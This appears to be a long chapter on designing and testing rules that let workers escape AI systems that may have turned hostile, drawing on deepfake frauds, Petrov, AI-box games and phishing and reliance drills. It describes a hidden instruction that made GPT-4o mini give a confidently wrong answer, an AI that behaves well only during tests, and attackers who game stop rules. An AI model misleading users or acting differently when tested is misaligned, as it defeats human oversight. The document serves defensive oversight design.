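Psychologists have studied personal if-then plans, called implementation intentions, for decades. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found that people with a plan did better than those without one by an average of 0.65 standard deviations ($d = 0.65$). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one.

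Later estimates are lower. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests in 2024, and The Behavioral Scientist gives their overall average as 0.36 (margin of error 0.33 to 0.40). For changes in behaviour alone, it was 0.27, which puts the average planner ahead of about 61% of non-planners. Some of the drop may reflect a different mix of outcomes. Publication bias, the tendency to publish mainly positive results, may also have inflated the figures. The Behavioral Scientist notes that corrections for this bias gave different estimates, so the 0.36 average is uncertain.

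Plans worked better when they took the form "if X, then Y", when people cared strongly about the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. So a worker is more likely to follow the rule after walking to the yellow area a few times while saying "if it asks me to keep a secret, I put the handset down" than after signing a page in the staff manual.

If half of all wearers would pull the connector without a plan, an effect of 0.27 would raise that share to about 61%. That gain is worth a minute's work, but it is far short of what is needed with a dangerous machine. Most of the tests also concern ordinary goals, where nobody is trying to prevent the cue in the "if" part of the plan, but an attacker who knows the plan can avoid that cue.

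Psychiatric advance directives, sometimes called Ulysses contracts, are closer to the case of a person whose judgement is under attack. Someone who has episodes of mania, for example, may write while well that doctors should treat them during the next episode even if they refuse. Schelling notes that such a contract impinges on all kinds of constitutional rights, and that what is best for the patient may conflict with much broader principles.

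Norway allows people to commit themselves irrevocably to three weeks of psychiatric treatment. Elster thinks the system doesn't work, because doctors have a right to keep the patient but no duty to do so. He suggests letting patients sue a hospital that releases them early. A warehouse could have the same problem if the shift lead may support a worker's decision to stop but doesn't have to.

There is better evidence for milder directives. De Jong and colleagues pooled randomised trials in 2016 and found that advance statements, in which patients set out how they want to be treated in a crisis, reduced compulsory admissions by about 23% (plausible range 2% to 40%). These statements generally don't bind anyone, so the trials support planning ahead with one's doctors rather than giving up the right to change one's mind. The comparison with a hostile machine is also loose, because an illness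 may distort a patient's judgement but can't search the directive for gaps as a machine could.

### A fraud that worked and one that failed

Two deepfake frauds do involve adversaries, criminals who used AI to imitate real people. In one, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put the suspicions aside. The employee then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, and afterward sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers.

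Police believe the fake colleagues put subtle peer pressure on the employee, Tech Monitor reports. The people on the call looked real, so the employee set aside a doubt about one message when the whole meeting seemed to agree. The employee discovered the fraud only after raising the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reports. All the money was gone by the time the police heard about it on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

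An executive at Ferrari did better in July 2024. Lepido (2024) describes the episode in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, citing unnamed people familiar with it. The executive received messages about a secret acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but sent from an unfamiliar number. In a phone call that followed, the voice convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed slightly mechanical intonations and said he needed to identify the caller. He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly.

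Lepido mentions no rule that told the executive to ask a question, and the executive seems to have thought of it during the call. This pair of cases therefore doesn't show that rules work better than judgement. Both men began with a suspicion, but only the executive tested his against something the caller didn't know.

A rule requiring a call to a known number in London before any confidential transfer would have helped at Arup because it wouldn't have depended on the employee's confidence. Even if the fake meeting had removed every doubt, the employee would still have had to make the call, and headquarters could have exposed the fraud before the transfer instead of afterwards. Arup may already have had such a rule, but a rule that people skip when a senior manager is in a hurry is no more binding than a personal plan.

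Two famous cases are not a sound basis for estimating a success rate, because reporters hear about spectacular losses and clever escapes much more often than about employees who made a routine call and lost nothing. The executive was also lucky that the caller had no access to his messages, which might well have included the book's title.

### An officer who set aside a warning

The best-known argument for judgement comes from a false alarm in the Soviet early-warning system. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Procedure required him to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm instead. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

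Petrov later explained that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. So he had some evidence that the satellites didn't supply, much as the Ferrari executive did. But he still put the odds of a real attack at about even.

The case is limited evidence. Much of the detail comes from Petrov's own later interviews. His superiors might have waited for the radar even if he had passed the warning on, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. He is known for his good judgement because the warning turned out to be false, and the same reasoning could have led an officer to dismiss a real one.

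Petrov's case still shows why a designer should avoid rules that leave no room for judgement before an irreversible step. Following the procedure could have contributed to a nuclear launch. The formula strongly favours judgement here, because acting on a false alarm would do enormous harm and the chance of a real attack on any given night was tiny. A worker who wrongly puts her handset down loses only a few minutes, so the case gives little reason to have workers deliberate before pressing pause.

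### Gatekeepers who changed their minds

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the opposite danger, that someone with a simple commitment will give it up. In 2002 he began a series of text-chat role-plays in which he played an AI confined to a sealed computer and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. The volunteers believed they could not be persuaded. They had to keep talking to him for at least two hours, but they could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and they won if they hadn't released it by the end.

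The first two gatekeepers both let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums of money, winning one and losing two. That makes three releases in five games, which is compatible with a true release rate from about 15% to 95%.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether they took the game seriously. The volunteers were not a random sample, no real AI took part, and releasing the imaginary one harmed nobody. The games therefore can't show how often people would give in when their own safety was at stake.

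They do show that "I will just say no" is not always enough, even for people who are sure of themselves. The gatekeepers had the weakest form of commitment and had to listen for two hours. The warehouse rule differs on both points, since the worker can't restart the scheduler alone and doesn't have to answer it.

### How an attacker can use the rule

An attacker who knows a written rule can avoid triggering it. If a company requires a phone call for transfers above $10,000, the attacker asks for $9,900. If a worker must stop when the scheduler keeps her past her finishing time, the scheduler can instead make her work dangerously fast until then. If this lowers the crude rule's success rate from 80% to 55%, the loss needed to justify the rule rises from 26 to 158, as in the table above. If the attacker pushes the rule's success rate below that of judgement, the rule does more harm than good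 on those attacks.

Provoking false stops takes longer but can remove the rule altogether. An intruder in the scheduler could harmlessly send workers towards closed doors several times a day, and each time they would stop, walk to the yellow area and wait for the shift lead. Once the rule was stopping 40% of sound runs, it would be worth keeping only for losses above 125. A manager who put the likely loss at 100 could sensibly suspend it, and the attacker could then begin the harmful attack. The Therac-25 operators learned to ignore warnings in much the same way, although no one was attacking their system.

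An attacker can also exploit an escape rule by triggering it on purpose. Many banks warn customers about callers who pretend to be from the fraud department. The caller says that thieves have got into the customer's account and asks her to move her money to a "safe account", which the caller controls. She loses her savings by doing what a careful person should do with a compromised account. Similarly, an attacker could fake a fault to make a car's passengers get out on a deserted road, or set off a fire alarm to make people gather where he wants them.

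The remedy is to decide the destination in advance, as well as the trigger. The bank customer should ring the number on her card, whatever the caller recommends, and the worker should go to the yellow area even if the handset suggests a better place. The designer also has to ask whether the person would be safe there if the alarm were false. If not, the rule should require the trigger to be checked before the person leaves, unless staying is likely to be worse.

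### Defences and their costs

An outside channel, such as the call to headquarters, is the most useful defence because it works against an attacker who knows the rule. But if the warehouse worker spent two minutes checking each of her 50 daily instructions, she would lose an hour and 40 minutes a day, so only instructions that could do irreversible harm should need a check every time. The channel also has to be set up and tested beforehand, because a phone number that arrives in the suspicious message is worthless and one that nobody has dialled for three years may not work.

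A second person is another check. *Picoeconomics* (Ainslie, 1992) recounts that the ancient physician Galen advised people to find someone who would point out their every error. If two people each miss half of all attacks independently, both miss only a quarter. If both watch the same fake video call, together they may still miss half, so the second person needs another source of facts.

In the Milgram-style experiments, people who saw a colleague refuse did not always refuse themselves, so requiring two keys, as suggested for the chemical store, is safer than relying on two people's opinions. A second key takes up another person's time and delays some work whenever that person is away. The delay can be dangerous if the action is an urgent rescue, so starting a system should require a second key, but stopping it never should.

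Secret or varied triggers make it harder to stay just below the line. Suppose a company telephones headquarters about every transfer over its limit and about a random one in five of the rest. An attacker who sends 15 transfers under the limit has only a 3.5% chance of escaping every call:

$$0.8^{15} \approx 0.035$$

On average, though, about four of the transfers would go through before the first call. Checking the first transfer to any new account would be better, and the random calls can then guard against attackers who use an old account.

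Chance works well here because the staff don't need to know which transfer comes next. A trigger that the controlled person has to recognise is harder to keep secret, because she and her colleagues must learn and practise it, and any of them might reveal it to a friendly voice on the handset. If the employer is the adversary, it will probably know the trigger already. Secrecy can also weaken her legal protection, since she can't easily prove she followed a rule that nobody was allowed to write down. It is safer to publish the right to stop and the place to go, and to keep secret only something small that she can change often, such as the question she and the shift lead use to identify each other.

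## Testing whether people can use the rule

Even with the triggers, outside checks and second keys in place, the designer doesn't know whether anyone will use them. Asking the workers and pressing the stop button are the two easiest tests, but neither shows whether a worker would escape from a scheduler that had begun acting against her interests.

### What questionnaires and switch tests miss

People are bad at predicting whether they will refuse. Milgram described his experiment to 110 people who had not taken part, and all of them expected that they would stop before the end.

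Teachers seem to misjudge themselves in a similar way. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts the same student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the experts were more likely to let an unfairly harsh score stand when they thought an AI had given it. A survey of their trust in AI would have suggested the opposite. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes one of the researchers saying that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

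Pressing the button tests only the last of the four stages of escape. The engineer who presses it knows where it is and when to press it, and nobody will punish her for it. In 2018, a self-driving test car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. An engineer testing that alert at a desk could have found that it worked perfectly. Boeing tested real pilots in a simulator but left out the other alarms they would have to handle.

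Even a fairly good result at every stage can add up to a poor one. Suppose that 90% of people recognise a malicious instruction, 80% of those decide to refuse it, 80% of those act in time, and the action takes effect in 90% of the remaining cases. The escape rate is then

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.52$$

Out of 1,000 people, 900 recognise the attack, 720 of them refuse, 576 of those act in time, and 518 escape. A perfect switch would raise the escape rate only from 52% to 58%. If all four stages were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time for 90% of people to escape.

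The calculation works only if each rate comes from people who got through the previous stage in the same run. If a tester tells a driver to brake as soon as the car swerves, the driver doesn't have to recognise the problem or decide what to do, so the measured rate of acting in time will be too high.

### A test of the whole escape

A better test puts people through all four stages without warning. For the warehouse, it could work as follows.

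The testers choose workers who will use the scheduler, including new staff, people on night shifts and people who read the handset in a second language. Testing substitutes can make the rule look worse or better than it is. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared real tutors with people from Prolific, an online recruitment service, on tutoring decisions. It found that the online participants followed wrong AI suggestions more often than the tutors did in several conditions, but not when the AI gave only a written explanation. The company's own engineers would probably have the opposite effect and make the rule look better.

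The workers then use the scheduler normally until they are used to it. Half an hour of good performance by the car was enough to make many of Volvo's test-track drivers trust it too much, but several weeks of ordinary shifts would be more realistic here. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that many studies cover only a single interaction, although people's reliance can change after a few rounds.

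One day, the handset tells a worker to fetch a drum from the closed chemical store. The testers have emptied the store, and an observer near the door can end the test at any moment. The handset behaves as a hijacked one might, giving her a plausible reason to hurry if she hesitates and displaying a message that her stop has been cancelled if she puts it down.

The testers record each stage separately.

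| Stage | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Whether she checks the door, the gauge or her shift card, and what she says she noticed |
| Refusal | Whether she decides not to go, and what the handset had told her by then |
| Action in time | How long she takes to put the handset down, and whether she does so before reaching the door |
| Effect | Whether the scheduler's control really ends, and whether her pay and rating are unchanged a month later |

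Recognition is the hardest to observe because a worker may hide her doubts, but a log of her actions can help. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and gave participants a search engine beside the chat. They recorded every action and whether the false information ended up in the finished work. Such a record can distinguish the failure of someone who looks up a false claim and uses it anyway from that of someone who never looks it up.

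Some workers should get an unusual but legitimate instruction instead, so that testers can count false stops. Otherwise, a worker who refused everything would get a perfect score. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured both missed errors and needless corrections when people reviewed an AI's writing plans and drafts. Participants tended to judge tasks with errors more accurately than tasks without them, possibly because people who expect errors also find some that aren't there.

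The company could test whether the new rule is better than the old sentence in the staff manual by randomly assigning workers to one or the other. Such trials are already common elsewhere in AI safety. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that decisions about deploying AI increasingly draw on studies, usually randomised, of how AI changes what people can do.

Afterwards, someone the worker knows asks her in person what she noticed, and only then tells her it was a test. If she learned this first, she might sincerely but wrongly remember being suspicious all along. The testers repeat the exercise some months later with a different instruction, because a second trip to the chemical store would mostly test whether she remembered the first.

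### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar idea, the reliance drill, in which organisations secretly add mistakes to the AI advice their staff use at work. Staff pass if they reject the bad advice. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone.

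An investigator can edit the AI's advice by hand or give the AI a hidden instruction to mislead the user. In one demonstration, such an instruction made OpenAI's GPT-4o mini choose the wrong heart condition in a medical exam question and give a short, confident explanation. Without the instruction, the model typically answered correctly.

The proposal has five steps: the organisation decides how to impair the AI, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for unintended harm, and corrects any over-reliance. Choosing the AI's mistake can be difficult, because it must not be too obvious and must make the advice worse than the person's own answer would have been. When speed matters as well as accuracy, a manager has to judge how many errors outweigh the time saved.

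The main example is an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients. As a drill, the AI would include a small but important medical error in perhaps one email in a thousand. The software would stop that email from going out, and doctors could suspend the drills if something urgent came up. A doctor who sent 50 emails a day would get a drill about once every 20 working days. That might keep her alert, but it would take years to measure one doctor's performance precisely, so the hospital would have to combine results from many doctors.

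Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that a drill in a live system could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. They think this risk is always too high in some settings, such as nuclear command, so drills there should take place in a separate training environment. They also acknowledge that staff may become anxious if they think somebody could trick them at any moment, and may start rejecting good advice or switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards, but this may not be enough for a hospital where morale is already low.

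They also sketch a trial to test whether drills work. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have AI advice, and the third would have the same advice plus one or two drill questions with feedback. If the drilled group followed bad advice less often but did worse overall, the drills would have made them too suspicious. The design is good, but nobody seems to have published results from it.

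A reliance drill would also fail to test whether a controlled person can act before a deadline. A doctor reading a draft can take her time and needs only to withhold the email, so the drill tests only whether she can recognize a bad draft and refuse to send it. The definition of over-reliance is also too narrow for an escape rule, because the wearer of a muscle-stimulation suit may need to stop the suit even if they can't open the window without help.

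### Randomised trials under EU law

The Parliament Magazine published a more ambitious proposal while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The writer argued that the checks a high-risk system must pass before sale should include randomised trials of whether people can oversee it effectively. The trials would have to show that overseers benefit from the system's good advice and ignore or correct its bad advice. The writer opposed deploying a system in its current form if overseers could not prevent its biases. In the writer's own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues cite a similar call for evidence that people can oversee AI systems before the law requires them to.

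The EU did not adopt this idea. The Act requires measures for human oversight but does not require a randomised trial of them, and no company seems to have published such a trial as part of an assessment under the Act. Companies may start to do so as the high-risk rules take effect, though nothing requires them to.

Like the grading trial, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) tested oversight outside the Act. A European bank gave a human adviser the final say over investment advice from an AI. This did not make the advice worse, which is reassuring given the concern that people will override good output. But nobody had tampered with the AI, so the trial provides little evidence about oversight during an attack. Customers were also more likely to follow the advice when a human was involved, so an adviser who misses a malicious recommendation could make it more persuasive.

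### What phishing drills achieve

Organisations have much more experience with simulated phishing, in which they send staff fake scam emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees advice about avoiding real scams. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, through eight monthly tests in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

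Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of email mattered far more. A message about the recipient's Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy got clicks from 30.8%. A hospital that tested only the first message could have reported that 98% of its staff were safe.

About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. Hundreds passed seven tests and failed the eighth. So passing one drill is weak evidence of how someone will do against an attacker who can keep trying different messages.

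The training may have had so little effect because people hardly looked at it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but did not complete it. This difference may reflect the sort of person who finishes training, although people who finished the non-interactive pages showed no such improvement.

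The trial also found no link between failing a test and the time since an employee's annual security training. Earlier studies that Ho, Mirian and colleagues review found that the gains from training disappeared after four or five months, or in one case after a month. Training backfired in a 15-month study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), where 801 people with training fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 without it. The researchers suggest that some people may have thought the company's security had protected them from a real attack.

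Phishing-style drills are therefore more useful for measuring whether a controlled person can use the rule than for teaching them to use it. A page of advice after a failed drill probably won't improve the warehouse's results much. Walking to the yellow area may teach more than reading about it, but the phishing trial didn't test physical practice. The trial's failure rates also don't apply to the warehouse, because clicking a link involves no deadline and no boss waiting for an answer.

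### Artificial threats in airport X-rays

Airports test their security staff much more often. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, and screeners get feedback as soon as they press a button to report a threat. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

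Researchers compared screeners' results on the artificial images with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better with the artificial images also did better in the covert tests. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than in the artificial tests. Average drill scores can therefore be a fair guide to who performs better but still overstate how well everyone would do against a real threat.

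A few tests are not enough to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues used a reliability scale on which 0 means that differences between people's scores are pure chance and 1 means that they are all real. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication. Reaching 0.9, a better basis for decisions about someone's job, took 481 images on average. By the end of the four years it would have taken 728, partly because most people then scored so high that their results hardly differed. No screener had seen that many images in the half-year.

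Scores rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. Performance also declines within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which the share of items that screeners with a high workload found fell by 2% after ten minutes, and then fell faster.

Artificial images appeared in about one bag in 34 at this airport, to counteract the rarity of real threats. A warehouse worker given false instructions at the same rate would get one or two a day and take about 70 working days to reach 100. That might be feasible for small errors she can check on the handset, but not for orders to enter a chemical store. Such frequent tests would also make her more alert than someone who had never met an attack. The airport's covert tests are a better model for measuring how she would cope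 with a rare attack, though frequent artificial tests are better for practice.

### Surprises in flight simulators

Unlike the other drills, a flight simulator can include conditions such as a deadline, physical controls and several alarms at once. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports on a test of 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. They handled emergencies well when the emergencies were presented as they had practised them. When similar emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots took longer to respond and had more trouble applying what they had learned.

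In a later experiment, 20 pilots had to recover from a stall, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. They followed the recovery procedure less well when surprised. Landman, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2018) that skills from predictable training may be "brittle" and that it was still not very clear how to train pilots for surprise. Another simulator experiment has since found that pilots who practised with unpredictable, varied scenarios coped better with a new one. Variety seems to help, but these are small studies of highly trained people.

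Of the established drills, this one carries over best to someone in a vehicle or a muscle-stimulation suit. The wearer could stand at a saw with no blade and practise pulling out the connector while the suit made a different unexpected movement each time. If the designer timed her only after saying "now", he would learn how fast she can pull a connector, which is the equivalent of the practised emergency.

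### How many trials are enough

If a rule works 90% of the time, the chance that it works in all $n$ independent trials is $0.9^n$. With 29 trials, this chance falls below 5%. So if 29 people in a row escape, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the rule works at least 90% of the time. Claiming a higher success rate requires many more trials, and a single failure also raises the number required considerably.

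| Reliability claimed with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 91% | 32 | 51 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The second row is the share of attacks a person had to stop in the earlier break-even example. The last row is the share needed to limit unstopped attacks to one run in 100,000. Hardly any company will stage 2,995 surprise attacks on its staff, so a person's judgement can't realistically be the only protection where the designer needs that level of safety.

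A small demonstration is very weak evidence that people can use a rule. A rule with the 52% escape rate calculated above would still work three times in a row about 14% of the time. But a rule that works 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure. A designer who expects some failures should plan a larger test and decide how many to allow before testing begins.

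The trials also have to be independent, so each should involve a different person who hasn't heard about the other trials. A worker tested 29 times will come to expect drills, and 29 workers tested in the same room may mostly copy the first one to act. Making the claim separately for three kinds of attack requires 87 people.

Repeating a test until the rule passes invalidates the result. A rule that works only 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-person test on a single attempt, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The company should therefore report every attempt.

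### What a drill can't reproduce

Once workers know that some dangerous instructions are tests, they will watch for them, and the measured escape rate will rise. Not telling workers about the drills would be more realistic but unfair, and they would find out after the first one anyway. UC San Diego Health told employees that tests would happen but not when, and assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. A warehouse could do the same and treat each worker's first drill as the most informative.

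Workers might also mistake a real attack for a drill. If a worker thinks the order to enter the chemical store is a test, she may obey it out of curiosity, and an attacker could encourage this by sending the message "this is only a drill, please continue". Under the rule, she should respond to every drill as though it were real. Only the shift lead should tell her that it was a drill, in person, once she has reached the yellow area.

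The equipment for running drills is also a risk because it can send an AI a hidden instruction to mislead its users, which is what an attacker would want to do. The company should keep this function disconnected between tests, or have a person deliver the false instruction another way.

Because tests require consent and must be safe, testers cannot really injure a wearer, threaten a worker's family or dismiss her for refusing, so nobody can directly measure how people behave under those pressures. The Milgram-style experiments ended at the tenth switch for the same reason. Drills are therefore more likely to overestimate how well people can use the rule than to underestimate it.

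A planted instruction tests the person's response, but the system may also behave differently under test. A hostile AI that could distinguish a test from normal use might shut down promptly in every drill and ignore the same command later, and a human attacker could wait until the testing was over. Running more drills won't solve this, so the designer has to test the stop on the assumption that the system's software is hostile, for example by using a separate meter to measure the current in the suit's wires after the wearer pulls the connector.

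### After a pass or a failure

A pass supports only the claim that people like those tested, with the same training, escape the kinds of attack in the drill at least as often as the numbers show. This may be enough to let them use the system for tasks where the remaining losses are acceptable. A pass doesn't cover a new kind of attack, a different group of workers or a major software update. It should also expire, and the phishing results suggest repeating the test within months.

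Recording each stage separately shows the designer what to change after a failure. If people didn't recognise the attack, the designer should replace the trigger with something easier to see, such as a locked door or a light on the electrode wires, because another reminder to be careful is unlikely to help. If people recognised the attack but obeyed, the rule may have left them afraid of losing pay, or made them argue with the handset. If they refused but acted too late, the stop should be automatic, for example a hardware limit that cuts the current whenever the arm moves too far. The limit needs its own tests for false stops.

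After any change, the designer has to test again on new people and restart the count from zero. If people still fail to escape too often, the system should have less control. The scheduler could suggest tasks for the shift lead to approve, and the suit could move only fingers, with a force the wearer can easily resist. Hunter and colleagues consider removing the AI from the workplace an extreme option, suited to systems that regularly make dangerous mistakes that staff fail to catch. Far fewer failures would justify removing a machine that can hold someone's hand against a saw.
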